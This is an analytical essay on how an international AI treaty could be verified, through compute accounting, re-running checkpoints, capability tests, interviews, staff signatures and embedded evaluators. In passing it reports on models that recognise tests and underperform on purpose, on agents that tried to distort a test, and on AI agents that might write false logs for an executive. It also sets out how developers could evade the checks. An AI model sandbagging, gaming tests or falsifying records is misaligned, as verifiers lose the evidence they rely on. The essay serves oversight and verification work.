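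Records made by the chips would be the most precise. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which result. Each chip would also keep a secure count of its certificates, so a developer couldn't delete one unnoticed. The verifier could then get the total number of operations from the chips instead of inferring it from power or time.

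H100s already count their operations, Ansari notes, but the counters are meant for debugging, and a hostile operator could easily interfere with them. No secure version exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Its security would also be in doubt, because Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' protections. Flaws in a chip's design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

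### Re-running a random sample

All these methods compare the chips' activity with the declarations, so they are useless if the declarations include invented work. A developer with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to explain might declare a fake job of that size. The verifier therefore also has to check that the declared jobs took place, which it can do by repeating small parts of them.

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints. The verifier can repeat the training between any two consecutive checkpoints, starting from the earlier one with the declared code and data. If the declaration is true, the result should match the later checkpoint. For inference, the verifier can repeat a sample of requests and compare the answers.

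If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 5 per cent of segments are false, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks doesn't depend on how much work the developer declared, which makes sampling attractive for large data centres. It does depend on the share that is false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector would need 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance of finding false records that make up 0.1 per cent of the total.

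In the example, a developer that invented a job of 10²⁴ FLOP to cover a forbidden run would have falsified 4 per cent of its declared 2.5 × 10²⁵. The verifier would need 74 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding this. If the declared work consisted of 10,000 equal segments, the verifier would have to repeat less than 1 per cent of it, which would take a thousand H100s about five and a half days. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computation needed for each check, but the developer would have to store more data.

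Sampling is thus far more precise than measuring the total. But the formula assumes the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will pick and can't change the records afterwards. The developer should therefore hand over fingerprints of all its checkpoints before the verifier draws the sample. The formula also applies only to falsehoods that affect many segments. If a single segment out of 10,000 is false, 74 checks have less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. The verifier should therefore always check the first segment of a run, which shows whether the developer trained a new model or continued from an old one.

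### What a match proves

A segment that re-runs correctly shows that the declared code and data lead to the declared result. It doesn't quite prove that the developer's chips did that work at that time. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to fabricate a record that would still pass, and further checks that make this harder. For instance, the verifier can require random starting values and a random order for the training data, which gives the developer less freedom to construct a convincing history. Compute accounting also limits how much computation a developer could secretly use for a fabrication.

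Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and new attacks may appear. In some reinforcement learning, a random data order is also impossible to fix in advance because the model generates its own training data as it learns. A program can also contain calculations that contribute nothing to its result, so the verifier has to read the code to check that the declared operations were necessary. Otherwise, a developer could claim more compute for a job than it took.

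Re-running honestly declared work doesn't always give exactly the same results, because chips round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought that developers could eliminate such differences for inference with little overhead, and that in some training experiments the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Cankaya and colleagues have since reported that inference is already exactly repeatable on many fast systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that achieves this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

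The verifier also needs somewhere to re-run the work. The developer won't hand over its code and models if the verifier could copy them, and the verifier won't trust the developer's own computers. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster where the verifier supplies and operates the chips while the developer controls what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The cluster would presumably also need several types of chip, since results may differ between them.

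Parts of such a system exist. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to inspect. AFTUNE first uses fingerprints to confirm that nobody has changed the stored records. It then reruns the customer's chosen layers and training steps in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields the calculation from the computer's owner. Each check covers a region small enough to fit within the environment's limited resources.

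A treaty verifier could use the same steps, but verifying a treaty is much harder than resolving a commercial dispute. A state would have far more money and time than a dishonest cloud company to break into the chip's protected area, and individual researchers have broken the same kinds of protection before.

### Two false declarations exposed by measurement

Arms inspectors have caught false declarations in similar ways. In 1992, North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Samples that the agency's inspectors took at the site pointed to more than one separation. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the proportions of the two reveal how long ago the separation took place.

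UNSCOM, the commission that the United Nations set up to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, compared how much growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, Iraq had imported with how much it declared using. Iraq said the imports were for hospital laboratories, but it had bought far more than hospitals could need and couldn't explain where the rest had gone. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological warfare agents but denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August, and Iraq then admitted to the weapons as well.

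A checkpoint is the nearest thing in AI to a plutonium sample. Its contents depend on how the developer made it, so a verifier can re-run a segment of the work to test whether the declared history would have produced it. But the developer can edit, replace or delete a checkpoint, whereas nobody can alter the rate at which plutonium decays. Chips also keep no residue of past calculations that an inspector could collect years later. The evidence therefore has to be secured during the work, with fingerprints or sealed instruments.

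Records of chip purchases, like the import records for growth medium, come partly from outside the country and give the verifier a total that the declarations must account for. Growth medium is either used up or still in a warehouse, so the country has to explain any missing tonne. But chips aren't used up, so the country can say they were idle, and purchase records can't refute that. Electricity is used up, but experiments by Kimpson and colleagues show that it corresponds only loosely to the amount of calculation.

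Neither discovery established what had happened. North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites where the agency suspected hidden nuclear waste, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The full extent of Iraq's programme emerged only after the defection. Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty who found a million unexplained chip-hours would likewise know that a declaration was false or incomplete, but not which model the developer had trained. The treaty would have to specify what happens next, for example whether inspectors may read the code or pause the chips until the developer explains the gap.

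### False totals, divided runs and better algorithms

Compute accounting and re-running work best against an executive who changes a figure in a summary. If the declared total is too low, some chip-hours are unaccounted for, and if somebody invents work to fill the gap, re-running a random sample will probably expose it. The executive would need accomplices who can interfere with the meters or fabricate convincing training records to defeat both checks.

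A divided run passes both checks if the verifier looks at each piece separately. The eleven runs in the earlier example all took place as declared, so the account balances and every segment re-runs correctly. Combining the copies may take too little compute to stand out in any total.

With ancestry records, the verifier could repeat a run's first segment and check whether the starting model named in the record leads to the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring a declared training history for any model used on a large scale. A developer could then build the combined model unnoticed but would have trouble using it, because inference would take many chip-hours, and to explain them the developer would have to declare the model and say where it came from.

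Compute accounting and re-running declared work don't detect better algorithms, because the chips do exactly as many operations as the developer declared and every re-run segment matches. Somebody has to test the resulting model to find out how much more it can do.

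## Capability tests of the models themselves

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, regardless of what its developer declared about how it was made. When better algorithms make a model more capable, the gain shows in its answers, even if every declared compute figure is true and nobody inside the company recognises a breach. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider tests of another country's models a more direct measure of progress than compute thresholds. A treaty could forbid models that score too high. Its members could also check declarations against scores and ask about any model that does far better than its declared compute would suggest.

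### A limit on what models may do

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that combines a compute threshold with compulsory audits of models. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Before a test could identify such a risk, negotiators would have to name the ability they feared, agree on how to measure it and decide which score was too high.

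The first two steps are largely unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework for relying on measurements that don't exist. The institute found no agreed way to evaluate whether a model can improve itself, escape human control, or help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The framework would leave a government centre to develop the methods later with the companies it measures.

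The United States has not settled what should follow a worrying test result. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how an export order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide for 18 days in June. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Rival states would need to agree in advance on both the test and its consequences.

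A general score is easier to obtain than a measure of one dangerous ability, but it can rank models in the wrong order for that ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. Those enforcing a treaty meant to slow automated AI research might therefore need to worry more about the model with the lower general score.

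The limit also needs a margin for measurement error and for progress between tests. Suppose a treaty banned models above 150 on this index, slightly more than the 147 that Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. A model's measured score could be one to three points too low. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer tested every three months could gain another 3.5 points between tests.

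Better post-training could add much more capability after the test. Some techniques improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates compute to capability, and by that relation the improvement equals half a year to a year of progress at the frontier, or roughly 7 to 14 points. To be safe, the verifier would have to intervene when a model scores somewhere between 130 and 138. The verifier would then stop a model like OpenAI's o1, which scores 143, even though the written limit allows that score.

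Testing checkpoints during training partly answers MIRI's objection that measuring a finished model may come too late. Compute doubles fewer than seven times between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the range in which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring, so a verifier could test after each doubling by running about seven tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) suggests that one doubling raises a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 30 to about 35 per cent. Increases of that size would give some warning, but a checkpoint has not yet had its post-training, so its score understates what the finished model will do.

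### Comparing scores with declared compute

The second use is to check declared compute, which doesn't require agreement on which abilities are dangerous. The verifier tests models whose compute it knows, works out how scores rise with compute, and predicts each newly declared model's score from its declared compute. A model that scores far above its prediction may have used more compute than its developer declared.

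The choice of test matters a good deal. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rise about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a model trained with four times the declared compute would score only about seven points higher than expected. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models score little better than guessing, so the test would reveal almost nothing about the runs that the draft treaty permits.

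MMLU-Pro works better at that scale. Mertens and colleagues combined data from Epoch AI, public leaderboards and other sources on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = −21.10 + 0.789 log₁₀ *C* + date + developer

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing and *C* is the training compute. The last two terms adjust for the period in which a model came out and for how efficient its developer usually is.

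A verifier that relied on the equation would wrongly suspect Meta of exceeding the draft treaty's limit tenfold when it trained Llama 2 70B. Meta used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. The model belongs to the earliest period, for which the date term is zero, and the term for Meta is 0.535, so the equation predicts a score of 15 per cent. The model was unusually good for its size and scored 30 per cent. The equation would predict that score only if the compute were about 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twelve times the real figure.

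Such models are common. Even after adjusting for date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile turns compute into score 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If this spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can calculate how often the check would flag different developers. In the table, the inventive developer is honest but has methods three times as efficient as its record suggests. One cheat declares only a quarter of its compute, as in the earlier example. The other combines eleven pieces into one model and presents it as the product of a single piece.

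| The check flags models that appear to have used more than | Ordinary honest developer | Inventive honest developer | Cheat who used 4 times the declared compute | Cheat who used 11 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times their declared compute | 22% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 times | 6% | 20% | 26% | 53% |
| 30 times | 1% | 6% | 8% | 24% |

A developer that triples its efficiency attracts suspicion almost as often as one that cheats by using four times its declared compute. Better statistics would not separate the two, because the score depends on effective compute, and tripling efficiency raises effective compute as much as tripling the amount of computation.

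False alarms would also outnumber real ones. If developers declared 100 models a year and five of the declarations understated compute fourfold, a threefold trigger would flag about 21 honest models and three dishonest ones.

A real verifier might do better, since part of the scatter comes from poor data. Developers of closed models publish little about their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and for many fine-tuned models Mertens and colleagues counted only the data behind the original model. Verified declarations would remove some of this noise. But a new developer has no record to compare with, and the most efficient developer in the data gets about 61 times as much from its compute as the average small developer. Specialised tests are even worse, since on a set of hard mathematics problems the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 186-fold, and even a tenfold trigger would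 flag about 13 per cent of ordinary honest models.

The prediction also goes out of date. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which have since become the strongest. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points for other models. A verifier that relied on older data would have repeatedly flagged reasoning models whose developers had reported their compute honestly. Updating the prediction fixes this, but if several developers understated their compute, their false figures would enter the baseline and make the next false figure look normal.

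Monitoring the whole field for a change in the pace of progress is not much more reliable. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. The paper recommends using the method to prompt an investigation, not as proof.

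### What to do about a suspicious score

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for an explanation. It could then investigate, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the chips, and finally impose partial penalties. A high score is ambiguous evidence, so the verifier would start by asking the developer to explain it. The verifier can follow up with compute accounting, more re-running and a search of the model's ancestry. If these checks find no missing compute, the most likely explanation is better methods, which the developer may have to show the verifier.

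For an honest developer, that means revealing a trade secret because its engineers did good work. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side wanted some inspections, but both feared espionage. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

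An AI treaty could set a similar quota for investigations triggered by test scores. At a tenfold trigger, 100 honest declarations alone would produce about six cases to investigate, so with a quota of three the verifier would have to choose among them.

### The road tests of Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official US laboratory tests for nitrogen oxide pollution. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit, while a car from another manufacturer mostly stayed within it. They had no informant and had not set out to expose a fraud.

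Their results showed that the two cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. A fault could have had the same effect, and Volkswagen at first offered technical explanations. American regulators spent more than a year testing cars and questioning the company. In September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new diesels, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and fully switched on the emission controls only during it. Prosecutors still had to establish who had ordered the software and who had known about it.

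A verifier who tests an unexpectedly capable model might learn from its score that it exceeds a capability limit, but not whether the developer used hidden compute, found a better algorithm or copied a stronger model.

Engineers wrote the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, so some employees knew what it did, yet the cars were on sale for years before outsiders measured their emissions. An AI model can learn from its training what tests look like, so it might behave differently under test without anyone having written code for that purpose, which would leave no engineer to confess.

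### Models that recognise tests

Models can already recognise many tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly on purpose, but Scher and Thiergart list deliberate underperformance, by developers or by the models themselves, among the reasons evaluations can miss a model's real abilities, and cite experiments from 2024 that demonstrated it.

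A model may also distort a test in its own favour, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. Under a treaty, inflated scores would cause false alarms and deflated scores would hide a breach, so a verifier has to examine how a model reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

A verifier can test a model by using it as an ordinary customer would. For publicly available models, Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the evaluations after release and comparing the results. A developer that can't tell the verifier from its customers can't easily make the model perform badly only for the verifier.

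This check is limited because developers often train public versions to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks much like inability. The verifier therefore also needs a version without those safeguards and permission to fine-tune it, since a little further training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. In one of the 2024 experiments, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a model to hide an ability, and a few good examples were often enough to restore it. That was an artificial case, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that sufficiently advanced systems are not underperforming.

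### Tests that wear out

Most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A treaty that named a particular test and score could be out of date before every party had ratified it.

The treaty could instead name the ability and let a technical body replace the tests. To keep scores comparable, the body would need to run some of the same models on both the old and new tests. The Rosetta Stone method uses such overlaps to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Few models do well on the newest and hardest tests, which a verifier would need most, so the method's estimates are least certain for those tests.

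Developers can also train on questions that leak. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, recommends combining classified tests with a public measure of computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review. She compares this to export controls, where governments have long published technical thresholds but kept their assessment methods secret. Her proposal is for one government, though. If the United States and China had to approve each other's tests, both would see the questions, and a good test of weapons knowledge could reveal some of that knowledge.

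### Models that never reach the verifier

A developer may keep its strongest model for its own use. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Withholding a model can be responsible, but it also shows that the products on sale are a poor guide to the models a developer has.

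Rules that apply at release miss models that developers never release. For example, an American executive order from June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers give the government access to a model up to thirty days before they release it. Baker and colleagues make the general point that even a perfect set of tests fails if the verifier doesn't know which models exist.

This gap is especially serious because a developer can do a lot with an internal model without anyone outside noticing. Scher and Thiergart expect some secret uses to have visible effects on the economy or military activity, but AI research and cyber operations would be hard to detect. A developer might also want a forbidden model most for those two uses.

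The treaty should require tests once a training run passes a compute threshold, whether or not the developer plans to release the model. An embedded evaluator could carry out the tests while training continues. Compute accounting could reveal heavy use of a model the developer did not list, but would probably miss one used by only a few researchers.

### Proof that the verifier tested the right model

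Once the developer submits a model, the verifier needs to know that it is the one in use. The verifier can take a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters and code during the test, take another where the model normally runs, and check that the two match. To connect the model with a declared training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running the last part of the training and comparing the result.

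Exact fingerprints are hard to use because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, sometimes to fix a problem the tests found. Scher and Thiergart propose a secure record of every change, so the verifier can check that the released version differs only slightly from the one it tested. Limiting the amount of change would still be a rough safeguard, because a little fine-tuning sometimes alters a model's abilities considerably.

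The fingerprint also has to come from a machine both sides trust. A protected area of the chip could run only code that both had approved and keep the developer's parameters and the verifier's questions secret. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart noted that this worked on Nvidia's H100 only when a model ran on a single chip, and that Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. They were unsure how hard it would be for a state to defeat this protection.

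The alternative is to test the model in a jointly controlled cluster like the one proposed for re-running declared work. Inspectors could then fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings, which question-and-answer tests don't allow. The verifier would still need to compare the model's fingerprint with fingerprints from the developer's own data centres, because testing in a secure cluster does not prove that the developer brought its best model.

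## Intelligence, interviews and filing rules that bring in more people

Inspectors can't test a model they don't know about, and they can't be sure what caused a suspicious score. If the only people who know are the five executives who falsified the declaration, they have little reason to tell inspectors. A verifier can still try to get the information from them. It can also insist on filing rules that make it impossible to file a false declaration without involving more than five people.

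### What spies can collect

Limiting a secret to five people protects it much better from informants than from data theft, because an intelligence service may not need to get near the five. In the earlier example, executives declared a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP as 2 × 10²³. Many employees handled the true figure, and since none of them knew it was incriminating, they probably guarded it no better than other company data. A spy who copied the scheduling logs would find about four times as many chip-hours as the declaration accounts for. If the spy's government receives the declarations as a party to the treaty, it would then have both the logs and the false declaration.

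A divided run is harder to expose by spying. The stolen logs would show eleven jobs that match their declarations, and the spy would still have to find the plan that connects the jobs or the software that joined the copies. If the planners met in person and wrote little down, the spy would have very little to intercept.

International inspectors mostly leave spying to states. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. States have spent decades building these agencies and already spy on each other, but an international agency allowed to spy would be a new danger to every member. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with strong ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each has its own reasons to catch the other breaking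 the treaty.

A state that discovers a breach through intelligence may keep quiet to protect its source, or because it is cheating too. If it shows other states an intercepted message to convince them, the accused state learns which channel to close. Otherwise, they have only its word. In February 2003, the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested mainly on one defector, who later admitted that he had made it up. A stolen table of chip-hours would be even easier to dispute, since anyone could have typed it.

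Secret intelligence is better used to guide inspectors to the right place. Random re-runs will probably miss a single false segment, but a tip that identifies the job lets inspectors go straight to it. If the re-run fails, others can check that evidence without knowing the source. Inspectors would have to mix these visits with random ones, because a well-aimed visit would otherwise reveal that somebody had talked.

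The declaring party may refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and that the other parties could presume the refusing party is hiding a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The other parties would then never have to cite the secret source in their case.

### Interviews with people who know nothing of the breach

Five executives who have agreed on a story can rehearse it, so questioning them directly will probably achieve little. Baker and colleagues think that people who collude may struggle to lie convincingly, but they rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear because it depends on how well the accomplices lie. Better lie detectors might help, but the researchers advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

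Innocent staff are more useful. An inspector can ask an engineer how many days the run lasted and a capacity planner how many chips it used, then compare their answers with the company's declaration. The engineer doesn't need to know what the company declared. For the divided run, the inspector can ask each of the eleven teams where its starting model came from and who collected the result. If several teams name the same colleague, the inspector should interview that person next.

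People misremember, so interviews can only catch large discrepancies. An engineer is unlikely to confuse nineteen days with five, but nobody could say from memory whether a run had used 10 per cent more compute than declared. If a treaty limits only compute, interviews also do nothing about better algorithms. Asking researchers what they have been working on becomes much more productive when a treaty bans certain research.

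The choice of interviewees matters as much as the questions. A declaring party that picks them needs to coach only the people it sends, but it would have to coach all hundred of its staff if the verifier picked ten of them at random. The verifier would need a complete staff list to draw from, and would have to check that list against another source, such as payroll records.

Interviewers could also learn things unrelated to the treaty, so Baker and colleagues would limit them to a narrow range of questions agreed in advance, although this also makes the answers easier to prepare. They mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers. This would be a compromise between using a rival's officials, whom the declaring party would suspect of stealing secrets, and creating a full international body, which would take longer.

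### Declarations that staff must read and sign

Whistleblower programmes depend on somebody noticing a contradiction, and filing rules can make that more likely. Baker and colleagues propose the simplest such rule, which would let employees privately check the declarations about their own work, with regular visits to premises that the verifier secures. The engineer who watched the run for nineteen days would then see the false figure, so the executives would no longer be the only people who knew about the lie.

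The check only works if the declaration lists each job separately, because an engineer can recognise a false figure for her own run but not a false total for the whole company. She also has to be on the list of people allowed to see the declaration, which the declaring party will presumably help to draw up. If a run were divided, she would find her piece described correctly, unless the declaration also had to name the earlier models from which the model was built. Even if she notices a false entry, the verifier still depends on her to report it.

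A treaty could require engineers and capacity planners to sign for the figures they supply. There is a precedent in American financial reporting. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies personally certify their financial reports. Many companies pass this duty down through sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign for their own figures.

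It is hard to tell how much fraud such signatures expose. The cases that Dyck and colleagues studied end in 2004, too soon after the Act to settle the question. Frauds that never happened because someone refused to sign also go uncounted. The main argument for sub-certification in a treaty is therefore that it involves more people.

Suppose 40 people must sign for a run's figures and all of them know that the declared figure is false. With the illustrative *p* of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 18 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the five executives. If signing becomes a formality, so that 30 sign without reading and only ten know, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

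Signing may matter more than the year that follows, because someone who would never contact a verifier may still refuse to put their name to a number they know is wrong. If each of the 40 had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them signed would be only 13 per cent. Anyone who refused would be an insider witness with a grievance. The verifier would also notice the missing signature, and the executives would have to explain it or find someone else to sign.

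The signatures only help if the signed pages go straight to the verifier. If the pages stop at the lawyer who drafts the summary, 40 people can honestly sign for 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the executives can still file 2 × 10²³. Signatures also lose their legal force when a state is behind the lie, because the state's prosecutors won't punish a false one, but they would still increase the number of people who know about the lie.

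Another rule would require developers to seal the raw logs, by sending the verifier their digital fingerprints, before anyone computes a total. An executive could then no longer have the logs changed to match a false summary. Someone would have to falsify them as the chips produced them, which would take different people and probably more of them. War on the Rocks describes a similar arrangement, in which national law would require developers, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both governments would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

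Sealing logs helps only if the verifier opens them or at least checks the totals against them. It may also fail to involve more people if AI agents keep the logs and will write whatever an executive asks for. Staff checks and signatures have the same problem, since a company where only four people understand the run can't provide 40 informed signatures.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

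An embedded evaluator with access close to an employee's can find out what the chips did, and a treaty could give them the declaration to compare it with, so they could have both things a witness needs. They took no part in the breach, and their job is to look for problems, so an ordinary employee's *p* does not apply to them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier developer to accept such teams in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The teams would report incidents, help assess how a company trains its models and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI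 Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In October, Anthropic let in its first team of outside evaluators with employee-level access. The six METR employees have offices, company computers and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

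OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement in the summer, which CNA describes in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November |
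|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Some technical staff; evaluators escorted on site | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories, and METR may criticise the redactions | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

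Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge, and points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's power to approve team members in many cases. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says they give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data.

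A treaty verifier would need at least the terms METR has at Anthropic, and some that METR doesn't have. The evaluators would need the declarations, the chip logs and a duty to report any mismatch to the verifier. Six people can't follow every job at a large developer, so they would have to choose what to examine without the developer's help.

Embedded evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic pays for the evaluation work of Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. The companies also invited these evaluators and can stop inviting them, whereas bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers. In November, Amodei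 proposed a law with five elements, including embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such a law could stop companies from sending evaluators away, but it would not help if the government itself were cheating.

Evaluators also learn much of what they know from employees, who have to feel safe talking to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a treaty would have to protect staff who answer evaluators' questions, because otherwise evaluators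 will hear only what management wants them to hear.

### The price of assurance

A government that lets outsiders look for a breach also lets them see things unrelated to it. In the test-ban talks of 1963, fear of espionage kept Moscow and Washington from agreeing on the number of inspections, and War on the Rocks argues that an AI treaty would face a worse version of the same problem. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might study a country's chip inventories, network traffic and use of its data centres. The monitor could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

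How much an inspection exposes depends on what is being inspected. War on the Rocks cites a comparison of missile silos and fermenters by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Satellites can monitor a silo, which has only one purpose, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who wants to find out which will see the rest of the factory. A large data centre is as easy to see from outside as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

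AI makes the trade-off between transparency and secrecy harder. A rival could use it to work out a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking compliance reports, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with much better models. If the parties respond by sharing less, they leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more intrusive checks.

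The same conflict has already appeared between partners who want to cooperate. In November, METR used internal data and staff interviews to report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. A treaty meant to slow AI down would have a similar reason to keep some of its inspectors' findings secret.

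One reply is to design checks that reveal only whether a party is complying with the treaty. A War on the Rocks essay calls this "filterability", meaning that the inspected party could confirm for itself what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The essay acknowledges that whether this could work for AI chips against a determined state is still conjecture. Baker and colleagues describe a cruder version, which limits what human auditors receive. In its strictest form, the auditors learn only whether the declaring party has complied. A looser form adds a fixed amount of detail, such as which parts of a declaration deserve a closer look. Volunteer auditors might also work in physical isolation to protect what they learn.

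Staff checks and signatures reveal little that is secret, because they rely on people who already know the secrets. An engineer who confirms the figure for her own run tells a rival state only that the figure is right. These rules therefore offer a good deal of assurance in an open society, but much less where the state can frighten the engineer into confirming a false figure. In such a country, a verifier would trust an outsider's word more than the engineer's, but the government would also be among the least willing to let an outsider in.

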